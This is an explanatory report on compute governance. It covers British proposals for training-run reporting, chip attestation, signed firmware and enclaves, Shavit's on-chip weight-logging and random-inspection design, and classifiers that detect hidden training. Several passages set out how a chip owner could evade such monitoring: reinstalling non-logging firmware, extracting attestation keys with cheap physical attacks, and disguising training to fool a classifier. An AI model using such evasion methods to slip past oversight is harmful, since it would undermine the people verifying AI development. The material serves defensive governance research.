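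The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, sent the panel a more cautious submission. In *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) set out why compute might be a sensible basis for rules. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and a more capable model can do more good and more harm. The quality of training data also matters, but there was no agreed way to measure it. Heim and Anderljung expected that over the "coming decades" compute would become an important factor in deciding how heavily to regulate a system.

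For the time being, Heim and Anderljung proposed conditions only on computing power that the government provided. If Britain created a fund to give researchers access to compute, larger allocations should require more review of how the researchers planned to foresee and prevent harm. The fund's managers would learn about each project from the application. Heim and Anderljung also wanted developers of risky models to offer them through an online interface instead of releasing the weights, so that the developers could see how people used the models and block some uses. They gave the example of scientists who had made a drug-discovery model search for poisons instead of medicines.

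The submission's proposals would not have given the government any information about private training runs. The submission's own evidence shows that this was a large gap. The compute used for notable models had been doubling every six months, and according to figures it cites, private laboratories had trained every record-setting model since 2016. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, had occupied thousands of chips for more than 64 days, at an estimated cost of $9 million to $23 million at cloud prices. Companies that could pay this much did not need a public fund and would not have had to accept its conditions.

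### The panel's report and the joint response

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, contains ten recommendations, mostly about investment, skills and security. Its panel was led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. Britain had 1.3 percent of the world's computing capacity and none of the 25 fastest machines, and the panel wanted the government to build more capacity.

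Ghahramani's panel complained that commercial providers publish no usage statistics, and it proposed a national body that would survey users and track supply and demand. The purpose was to decide where to spend public money. National totals could show that Britain was short of AI chips without showing that any particular company was training a large model.

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, five researchers replied that the government had missed an opportunity. Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and Anderljung, who had contributed to the two submissions, were joined by Sastry of OpenAI. They wrote for themselves, not for GovAI, which also published the response. The five noted that the panel had acknowledged "novel risks" from AI that uses a lot of compute, but had given them one short paragraph and no practical recommendations.

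They offered four ideas, two of which developed the reporting plan and the conditions on public computing from 2022.

| Proposal | Who would learn something | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence | The government | Which companies are training the largest models |
| Providers of computing power check customers who use very large amounts for AI | The provider | Who the customer is, whether it is on a blacklist, and whether its work might aid human rights abuses |
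| Researchers meet extra conditions for large amounts of public computing power | The managers of the public resource, or outside reviewers | Whether the project meets standards of responsible use |
| Academics get access to leading companies' models through an online interface | Academic researchers | How the models behave |

None of these proposals required a change to the chips. Requiring a licence would have given the government much more power than requiring a report, because the government could have refused permission before training began. Whittlestone and colleagues mentioned licensing only as a future possibility, and again suggested a voluntary pilot as the first step.

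The customer checks were modelled on rules that require banks to know who their customers are, to prevent tax evasion and money laundering. Whittlestone and colleagues expected the checks to affect only a handful of customers. Under the proposal, the information would stay with the provider. If providers had also passed it to the government, officials could have compared a developer's report with the provider's records, except where developers owned their data centres.

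The response also gave no figure for the threshold and no rule for calculating compute, which was reasonable in a short reply meant to put the subject on the agenda. It did show that people inside the industry supported compute governance, and its authors could cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had recently written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale".

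### From a white paper to a reporting form

The UK government soon raised the idea as a possibility in its white paper on AI regulation, also published in March 2023. It said that the compute used to train large language models is "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. The wording is close to that of the 2022 submission, which suggests that officials had read it. The government added that monitoring compute could involve compulsory reporting for models "over a certain size", but did not explain whether size meant compute or the number of weights. It then called specific regulation of such models premature and asked the public whether measuring compute might be a useful tool.

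Later that year, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* set out how a voluntary pilot might run, drawing on interviews with policy researchers, officials and staff at leading laboratories. One reason they gave for the pilot was that less information was becoming public. Whittlestone had proposed two years earlier that officials rely on reading papers, but they could no longer do so after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how much compute it used.

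Under the pilot, a laboratory would send a "training run report" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small government unit. It would send the first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and before and after release. Each report would cover the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the total compute, the training time in chip-hours, the number, type and location of the chips, how they were connected and who provided them. Three people could run the scheme, two of them technical experts.

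Officials could estimate the compute themselves from the type of chip and the training time, then compare it with the declared total. However, a laboratory could easily report false figures that were consistent with each other, and the pilot gave nobody the power to visit the data centre or question the provider.

Mulani and Whittlestone were more concerned with keeping honest laboratories in the scheme. A leak could reveal a company's plans to a competitor, so they wanted only a few trusted officials to see the full reports. They also worried that laboratories required to share their test results might stop running tests that could reveal dangers. The government might therefore have to promise to limit how it used the information, and perhaps offer some protection from legal liability.

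Others took up the request for advance notice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) urged the British government to monitor compute use and to ask leading laboratories to tell it when they began large training runs. The government created an AI Safety Institute that year but did not make such reports compulsory. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) has a list similar to the British pilot's, with the expected start and end dates, expected compute, and the cluster's location and ownership.

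These lists describe the chips used in a declared run. The auditor imagined in 2020 also needed to know how many chips the laboratory had in total, because undeclared work would appear only as a difference between that total and the number declared. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets minimum requirements for governments, which are mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers. The stockpile reports would supply the total, but a company could understate it, so a government that did not trust the company would need evidence from the chips themselves or from the firms that made and sold them.

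## The chip security features the proposals relied on

A log kept on a chip is poor evidence if the chip's owner could have forged it. To address this, the proposals relied on security features that chipmakers had developed for other purposes, mostly to prevent hacking, theft and piracy. Shavit assumed that an AI chip could check its firmware before running it, prove to a remote party which firmware it was running, reject older versions, and sign and encrypt messages. The firmware would also need to pause the chip and read its memory to log snapshots of the weights.

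By 2023, phones, laptops and game consoles already had most of the security features the proposals relied on, but AI chips lagged behind. Features that protect a device against thieves do not necessarily work against its owner.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a Verifier check what a chip is running without visiting it. It relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. Producing a signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it.

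1. At the factory, the chipmaker puts a unique private key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia fuses the private key into its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, where neither software nor firmware can read it.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a hash of the firmware before the firmware runs. Engineers call this hash a measurement. If start-up has several stages, each stage measures the next, and the chip combines the results by the rule *new value = hash(old value, latest measurement)*. A change to any stage produces a different final value.
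3. The Verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together. Without the random number, the owner could replay a statement that the chip signed last month, before a change of firmware.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, then looks for the measurement on a list of approved firmware.

The private key and the unalterable start-up program belong to the chip's root of trust, the protected part that its other security features depend on. Anyone who copies the private key can sign any statement on another computer, and it will still pass the Verifier's checks.

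A correct measurement identifies the firmware that started but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy, so someone the Verifier trusts must have examined that firmware first. The Verifier also has to know which machine it is talking to, which has proved difficult. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted internet connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, so a customer could verify a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

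A Verifier could be deceived if a chip that had done no forbidden training responded to an attestation request in place of one that had. Giving each chip a unique key helps prevent this, but only if the Verifier already has a registry of the chips that should respond.

### Signed firmware, fuses and enclaves

Attestation reports what is running but doesn't stop the owner from running something else. Signed firmware prevents this because the chip contains the chipmaker's public key and starts only firmware that the chipmaker has signed. iPhones have worked this way for years, and Shavit points to Apple's similar control over which apps they will run. For monitoring, the chipmaker would sign only firmware that keeps the required log.

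Signing the firmware gives the chipmaker a great deal of power. If a government suspects the chipmaker of hiding a back door in the firmware to help a rival, the signature offers no reassurance, because the chipmaker would have signed the back door too. Shavit raises this as an additional difficulty when the Prover is a powerful state.

Old firmware is another problem because its signature remains valid. If a chipmaker signed a version without logging in 2022 and one with logging in 2024, the owner could reinstall the 2022 version to avoid logging. Anti-rollback protection prevents this by permanently recording the oldest acceptable version, often in microscopic fuses that the chip can burn but not repair. The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017 with an Nvidia processor, burns fuses during some updates and then won't start older system software.

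An owner could still run the old firmware all year and install the logging version the day before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit suggests that chips may have to attest at an earlier date that they have updated.

When nobody can change a chip's start-up code, the code is more trustworthy, but its mistakes are permanent. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Switch's start-up code, and no update could repair the consoles that Nintendo had already sold.

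A trusted platform module is a small security component, either a separate chip or part of the main processor, that stores keys and measurements of the software loaded at start-up. Microsoft has required one for Windows 11 since 2021, so most new PCs had one by 2023. Windows can use it to withhold the key to an encrypted disk if someone has tampered with the start-up software. In an AI server, the module can help verify the software on the host, the ordinary processor that directs the AI chips. It doesn't measure what the AI chips themselves are running.

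Trusted execution environments are the secure enclaves that Brundage and colleagues wanted for AI chips. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. AMD has offered this on its EPYC server processors since 2021 under the name SEV-SNP, which protects an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent). The customer uses remote attestation to confirm that the enclave is genuine before sending it anything secret. According to *TEE.fail*, a research project at Georgia Tech, people had come to use enclaves for confidential cryptocurrency transactions, training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats.

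### What AI chips had, and when

In 2020 only ordinary processors had enclaves. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a small network that researchers trained inside an enclave with a system called Myelin, which took only about 5 percent longer than usual. But nobody would use such a processor for a large training run, and if it sends work to an AI chip that has no enclave, the data is no longer protected.

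In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia released a card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it by about half. Signed firmware helped enforce the limit, and Shavit cites this firmware as an example of the mechanism that logging would need.

The mining limiter resembles training-run monitoring more closely than most security features do, because it worked against the wishes of the card's owner. Within a month of the limiter's launch, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit from the RTX 3060. By May 2022, miners could use software to restore the limited cards to full speed. Nvidia also had an easier task than a Verifier would, since it only needed to recognise one well-known calculation. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell a neural network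 training job from other heavy computing.

The H100, which Nvidia announced in March 2022, was the company's first AI chip with enclaves, a feature Nvidia calls confidential computing. The software to use it became available only in 2023, as a preview, so few customers could have tried the feature when Shavit was writing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says the feature is meant to let customers send sensitive work to a public cloud while keeping their data secret and unaltered, and reports that Nvidia was still adding software support gradually.

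Confidential computing has improved since. Nvidia says that on Blackwell systems it covers up to eight connected chips and encrypts the traffic between them. Finished models run this way at up to 98 percent of normal speed. Training is harder because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs more than 10,000 chips working together for months. In June 2026 Nvidia described plans to attest a whole rack of its next system, Vera Rubin, as one trusted machine. The rack would contain dozens of AI chips, processors and network switches, still far fewer than a training cluster has.

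Outsiders cannot easily check how Nvidia's system works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM Research paper, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and the IBM researchers had to piece together a picture of the design themselves. A cloud customer may be content to trust Nvidia, but China would have less reason to, whether it was checking an American company or being checked through American chips.

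As a remedy, Shavit suggested an open-source root of trust, whose design anyone can examine for back doors. Google's OpenTitan project had produced one, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use another, Caliptra, in their own chips. In particular, Shavit wanted outsiders to be able to confirm that nobody can change the chip's built-in identity number, that the chip starts only signed firmware, and that an attacker cannot extract its keys by observing it from outside.

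A Verifier who has read the open plans must still establish that the factory built the chip to those plans and that nobody altered or swapped it on the way to the data centre. Shavit treated supply-chain attacks as a global problem outside the scope of the design. The root of trust is also a small part of an AI chip, and publishing its design does not make public the much larger body of firmware that it measures.

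In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated how enclaves could help govern AI. A developer could lend a model to another organisation, which would run it on its own machine without being able to read the weights. The developer could limit how much the borrower used the model, or cut off access. Unlike most cloud security, this restricts what people can do with a machine they control. But the demonstration covered the use of a finished model rather than its training, and its controls would hold only as long as the borrower could not break the enclave.

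### When the owner is the adversary

Chipmakers sell these features to people who want to protect their own property. A Verifier would use the same features to constrain those people.

| Feature | What customers use it for | What a Verifier would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Keeping an intruder from installing malicious firmware | Keeping the owner from installing firmware that does not log |
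| Anti-rollback protection | Keeping an intruder from bringing back a known flaw | Keeping the owner from returning to firmware without logging |
| Remote attestation | Checking a rented machine before sending it data | Checking a machine whose owner may want to deceive the Verifier |
| Trusted execution environment | Hiding a customer's data from the cloud company and other intruders | Keeping the owner from altering the evidence |

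Unlike a remote hacker, the owner possesses the machine and has plenty of time to attack it. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip, which a Prover always has, can defeat both its attestation and its signed-firmware requirement.

Recent research has confirmed this on current products. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that it had defeated the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a Prover has both. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The team could also extract the keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker forge convincing attestations for a machine that no longer had any protection.

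Nvidia's AI chips were affected too, although the team did not break into them directly. Nvidia's confidential computing relies partly on an enclave in the host processor, so a compromised host undermines the AI chip's attestation. As a fallback for AI chips with no attestation hardware, Shavit suggested permanently joining each one to a host processor that has it, but the combination would be only as trustworthy as the host.

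Neither Intel nor AMD treated the finding as a fault in its product. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. Intel restated this position for its own enclaves in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Goodin also accused companies large and small of exaggerating what enclaves can do.

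The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks makes sense if the attacker is a remote hacker and the server sits in a guarded building. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejected it in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A customer who does not trust the cloud company has to worry about its staff, who can walk up to the server. Whichever view is right about cloud computing, the chipmakers exclude the main case that matters for verification between states, where the Prover owns the building and employs the guards.

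In September 2026, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported another attack, which works against both companies' enclaves if the attacker controls the server and has physical access to it. In November, *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) described how someone with physical access to an Nvidia mining card had removed limits set at the factory. Nvidia had built the card as a deliberately weaker version of the A100, the AI chip that preceded the H100. The owner gained access to 80 gigabytes of memory, although the claim that the card then outran an A100 rests on a single test. The card attack didn't involve an enclave, but it is relevant to any rule that depends on selling chips with some of their abilities switched off.

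In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, AMD again classed an attack as outside its threat model because it needed physical access, but this time it issued fixes anyway as an extra layer of defence. Chipmakers can evidently do something about some physical attacks when they choose to, and a government that bought many chips or regulated their sale could press them to do more.

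Hiding a training run on 10,000 chips is much harder for a Prover than defeating the security of one server in a laboratory. The Prover would have to tamper with a large share of the machines and keep them working together, while the Verifier would need to catch only one. Shavit's design relies on this difference by having inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. It assumes that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip's packaging shows any attempt to open it.

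The 2025 attack somewhat weakens that assumption, because it did not require anyone to damage the processor. An inspector who looked only at the chip might find nothing wrong, and an intact chip is much weaker evidence once its owner has copied a key. Inspectors would probably have to examine the whole server and find a way to replace keys that might have leaked. The existing features may still be enough against a company that fears prosecution, as Shavit expected them to be for most Provers. They make cheating more work for a state, but the Verifier still needs physical inspections in that case.

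### Chips already sold

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, proposed requiring security features on the most advanced chips. These features could check compliance with export controls, monitor a chip's activity without exposing trade secrets, limit how many chips can connect to each other, or shut chips down remotely in an emergency. Muehlhauser wrote that firmware updates could add these functions to chips already in use, though some would resist tampering better if built into the silicon. The proposal was one item in a list of personal, explicitly tentative ideas, and he gave no technical argument for it.

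Shavit had been more pessimistic a month earlier. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and many lacked the hardware features that the design required. Retrofitting those chips might be impossible, and governments might not even be able to find them. Shavit took some comfort in the prospect of newer, faster chips gradually making the old ones less important.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the problem. A firmware update can add a program that makes a chip count its operations, save a hash or reduce its speed, if the chip already has the necessary circuits, but it cannot add a private key that was never exposed, a fuse, or start-up code that nobody can alter. If a chip lacks those features, its owner can install the new firmware, wait for the Verifier to approve it, and then replace it. Muehlhauser's claim is therefore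 most plausible for recent chips with a root of trust, and for owners who are not trying very hard to cheat.

Later events support the first half of this claim. AMD's 2025 and 2026 fixes went to server processors that customers already owned, including the 7003 series from 2021. In June 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* that an AMD firmware update had silently turned off memory encryption on consumer processors. The feature still worked on the more expensive Pro models, and AMD would not explain the change. Four days later, after complaints, AMD promised to restore it on the Ryzen 9000 series with another update, according to Roach (2026) in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*.

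A chipmaker can thus switch a security function on or off years after selling the chip. The Ryzen chips already had the encryption circuits, so the episode provides little evidence about chips that lack the necessary hardware. This ability could help a Verifier, but it also creates a risk. If AMD can remove a protection without telling its customers, a chipmaker under pressure from its government could remove a logging function just as quietly, unless someone outside the company checks the measurements.

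Updates also work only if owners install them. Nvidia avoided this problem with its mining limiter by putting it only on new cards. A developer that wants to hide a training run has reason to refuse an update, and a data centre without an internet connection may never receive one. A government can legally require companies on its own territory to install updates, but it cannot compel installation on chips that are abroad or whose location it does not know.

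Later researchers have mostly treated firmware as a quick first step. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows the same team's earlier proposal for a firmware off-switch, which would use security hardware that chips already have and which the team considered the fastest route. The 2025 paper moves the switch into the chip itself to make it sturdier, so it would not work on existing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) develops another function from Muehlhauser's list, a way to confirm how many chips an owner has connected and, if regulators authorise it, to cap the number. The Center for a New American Security's January 2024 report also started from features already present on many chips.

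Nobody has yet used a firmware update to add training-run logging to a large stock of AI chips against the owner's will, so Muehlhauser's optimism remains untested in the most important case. Shavit's hope that old chips would become less important has partly come true, since the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks now has far more computing power than any owner could assemble from the chips of 2020.

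But old chips lose importance only relative to new ones. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, 50,000 of them would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months, but would need two and a half years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A Verifier enforcing a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore still have to account for old chips, even if one concerned with the largest models in the world could ignore them.

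## Logging on the chip and random inspection: Shavit's design of March 2023

Attestation lets a Verifier trust what a chip reports about its firmware. Shavit's design uses that trust to find out whether a chip took part in a forbidden training run weeks or months earlier. It works as a chain of five guarantees:

1. Anyone who wants to train a large model has to use chips that the Verifier knows about.
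2. Those chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The Prover must report each fingerprint and account for it by showing which training run produced it.
3. If the Prover hides the logs from every chip in a run, inspectors who examine a random sample of its chips will probably pick at least one of them.
4. If the Prover invents a history for a fingerprint, tests of that history will expose the fake.
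5. If the history is genuine and the run broke a rule, the Verifier can tell.

Testing the histories is a separate research problem, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable method for it. The rest of the design is meant to give inspectors at least one genuine fingerprint from every large run, because one is enough for them to start from.

### How a chip takes a snapshot

During training, each chip's fast memory holds a part of the model's weights, called a shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and every update changes them. Even if the chip recorded only one bit per weight, a shard could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same shard.

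The firmware takes a weight snapshot in four steps:

1. At a random moment, it interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the shard to the host processor, which saves the copy in the Prover's own storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard, using the AI chip's processing power to do this quickly.
4. It puts the hash where the Prover cannot change it. This can be memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.

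The Verifier receives only the hash. Later it can ask the Prover for the matching shard, and the Prover cannot hand over the weights of a harmless model instead.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a Prover who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. Shavit's examples assume an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. Chips in a training run are synchronized, so when one stops, the others may have to wait. A cluster of 16,384 chips, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 1,640 snapshots a day, or one every 53 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole cluster for a second, the run would lose about 2 percent of its time. A trusted server could order fewer snapshots, but the Prover might then swap the weights before passing the order on to the chips.

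A Prover might also delete some logs, or run non-logging firmware between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest detecting both with counters that can only go up. One would record how many logs the chip had made, so that inspectors could tell if any were missing. Another would advance whenever the chip ran without properly signed firmware.

### Inspection and the registry

Because a state may be able to forge remote reports from its own chips, the Verifier also has an inspector examine chips chosen at random. The inspector first checks that the serial number burned into each chip matches the one the Verifier asked for, which shows that the Prover has not secretly sold that chip. The inspector then compares the hashes on the chip with the Prover's reports and looks for physical signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

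The inspector can travel to the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage drives from the servers and send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit expected security-conscious owners to prefer the second option, since it keeps inspectors out of their buildings.

Without logs, an inspector can count a data centre's chips and see how they are wired together, but cannot learn what the chips computed last month. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) judge that data-centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

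The design places a considerable burden on honest owners. A shard does not show whether it came from a large or small model, so the Prover must keep a full record of every run on its chips, including small experiments. Shavit hoped someone would find a simpler way to prove that a chip had done only short runs.

The Verifier would draw its sample from the chip registry, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips. Monitors would count the chips at these plants and follow them through packaging to their first owner. If any went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible.

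The registry would link each chip's unique number to its owner, who would have to report resales and breakages. If an owner reported losing a large number of chips, the Verifier would investigate. An international consortium would run the registry, because no single government can watch the whole supply chain. The few individuals who buy data-centre chips could be exempt. Inspections would also check the registry's accuracy, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

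### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as:

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))) ] × (T_m ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | GPT-3, owner of 1,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP, owner of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of detection that the Verifier wants | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10^26 |
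| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 | 365 |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 | 30 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 20 | About 6 |
| 365 × s ÷ T_m | Chips to inspect in a year | About 242 | About 75 |

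The formula starts from the chance that one randomly chosen chip will reveal the run. Finishing a run of H operations in T days takes at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, where a is the number of operations one chip performs per day. Dividing this by C, the owner's total number of chips, gives the share that the run occupies. For GPT-3, this is ten chips out of 1,000, or 1 percent.

Inspecting one of those ten chips yields evidence only if the chip has taken a snapshot. Snapshots occur at random but at a steady average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that a chip takes none in one period is e^(−f × T_m), where f is the average number of snapshots per day and T_m is the length of the period in days. At 0.1 a day for 30 days, a chip takes three snapshots on average and has a 5 percent chance of taking none. Multiplying the 1 percent chance of picking one of the ten chips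 by the 95 percent chance that it has taken a snapshot gives each inspection about a 0.95 percent chance of finding evidence.

The chance that an inspection finds nothing is 99.05 percent, and the chance that a series of inspections all find nothing is 0.9905 multiplied by itself once for each inspection. The Verifier wants this to fall to 10 percent, which takes about 242 inspections. The logarithms in the formula solve for that number. Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning to decide how many containers to measure. The final term, T_m ÷ T, divides the inspections among the monitoring periods, since a year-long run gives inspectors about twelve chances to find it. (The caption to Shavit's own worked examples gives T as 30 days, but the results match a year-long run with inspections every 30 days.)

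A run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 3,171 H100s for a year, or 3.2 percent of the chips of an owner with 100,000. Each inspection has about a 3 percent chance of success, so 75 a year are enough. This owner has a hundred times as many chips as the one in the GPT-3 case but needs fewer inspections, because the run uses a larger share of its chips. With these settings, the number of inspections needed each year is about 2.4 times the owner's total chips divided by the chips in the run.

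The 90 percent chance of detection applies to the whole year. In any one month the chance is only about 17 percent, so a Verifier that wanted to stop a run early would have to aim for a smaller H and inspect more chips.

If H is the legal limit, a snapshot from before the run reached H does not prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. The formula therefore gives the chance of catching a run that continues to twice the limit. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier would have to set the limit at half that, which raises the number of inspections from 75 to about 152. Shavit thought missing a violation of less than twice the limit might not matter much, because models improve slowly as compute increases.

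The formula assumes that every chip works at its peak speed, which raises the number of inspections required. At the rate Meta measured, the larger run would need about 7,900 chips, and 29 inspections a year would be enough. But the formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a chip that took part, either from its log or from signs of tampering. If they missed half of these chips, they would need about twice as many inspections.

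### Training more slowly or more quickly

A Prover could use fewer chips for longer, which would make each inspection less likely to select one of them, but the run would then go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that making a run up to a hundred times as long reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

Using many chips for a short time, so that most of them might take no snapshot, does not help the Prover either. The total chip-time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they are spread over more chips. Shavit proved that this can only raise the chance of detection. For example, a run the size of GPT-3 that finished in 30 days would occupy 121 of the 1,000 chips, and the usual 20 inspections would catch it about 91 percent of the time.

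### An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor AI chips worldwide. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

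A thousand chips a year is about four per working day. Shavit gives no source for this rate, which is most plausible if owners bring their chips to a central site. It could be far too high if inspectors have to search whole servers for signs of tampering, as the 2025 attacks on secure enclaves suggest. The estimate also leaves out everyone who would maintain the registry, watch the factories or check the training records.

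The number of inspectors needed depends on the size of the runs they are trying to detect. With the same 10 million chips, detecting runs of 10^26 FLOP would take about 23 inspectors, while detecting runs the size of GPT-3 would take about 7,300. The number also rises in proportion to the world's computing power, and would rise further if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so a world with 10 million was not far off.

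### Finding the weights in memory

A chip's memory holds training data and intermediate results as well as the weights, and different programs store the weights in different places. The firmware has to identify which part to hash. If the Prover could direct it to the wrong part, the log would be worthless.

Shavit suggested that the chip could log the memory regions where the Prover claimed to keep the weights, along with a copy of the compiled program. The Verifier could later match the program to its source code and work out where the program had actually stored the weights. But the source code is secret, so the parties would need a way to check it without revealing it. A more intrusive option would require a trusted server to approve each program before the chip could run it.

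Baker and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025. The Prover declares where the weights and data will be when it loads a job, and software on the chips checks this declaration against the code and how data moves. During training, for example, chips regularly exchange and combine results in a recognisable pattern that involves the weights. A Prover could still disguise the weights or encode them in harmless-looking data, which the researchers list among the main unsolved problems for on-chip verification.

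### Telling training from other computing

The firmware also has to detect when a chip is training a model, since AI chips do other work too. Shavit had no straightforward method for this, but researchers have since made more progress on it than on any of the other difficulties.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It misclassified other work as training about 3 percent of the time. At that rate, a Verifier could use the alarms to decide which chips to examine more closely, but could not treat every alarm as a violation.

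Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier to detect them. They slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining and mixed small amounts of training into the ordinary use of a finished model. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier's internals, and one disguise was to train only while a copy of that classifier detected no training. The improved classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of such disguises when the particular method was new to it, and at least 99.6 percent when the training was spread over several chips. This is encouraging because large runs use thousands of chips, but the biggest test used only eight.

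Some evidence of training is difficult to remove. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as producing the model's output, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as running the finished model. An evader can spread this energy use over a longer period, but training then takes longer.

A chip's owner can cheat more easily by falsifying the readings or replaying old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against such an owner only if the chip protects the readings from tampering and signs them, and the Verifier can confirm that the monitoring software is genuine.

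In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a way to monitor a chip without relying on its owner's measurements. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier needed five seconds of current data to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update.

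The researchers tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time with no prior examples of the method. The fourth trained only a small set of added weights and hid those updates among ordinary use of the model. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the drop in power. But the Verifier would need physical access to the chips and would probably have to be on site continuously.

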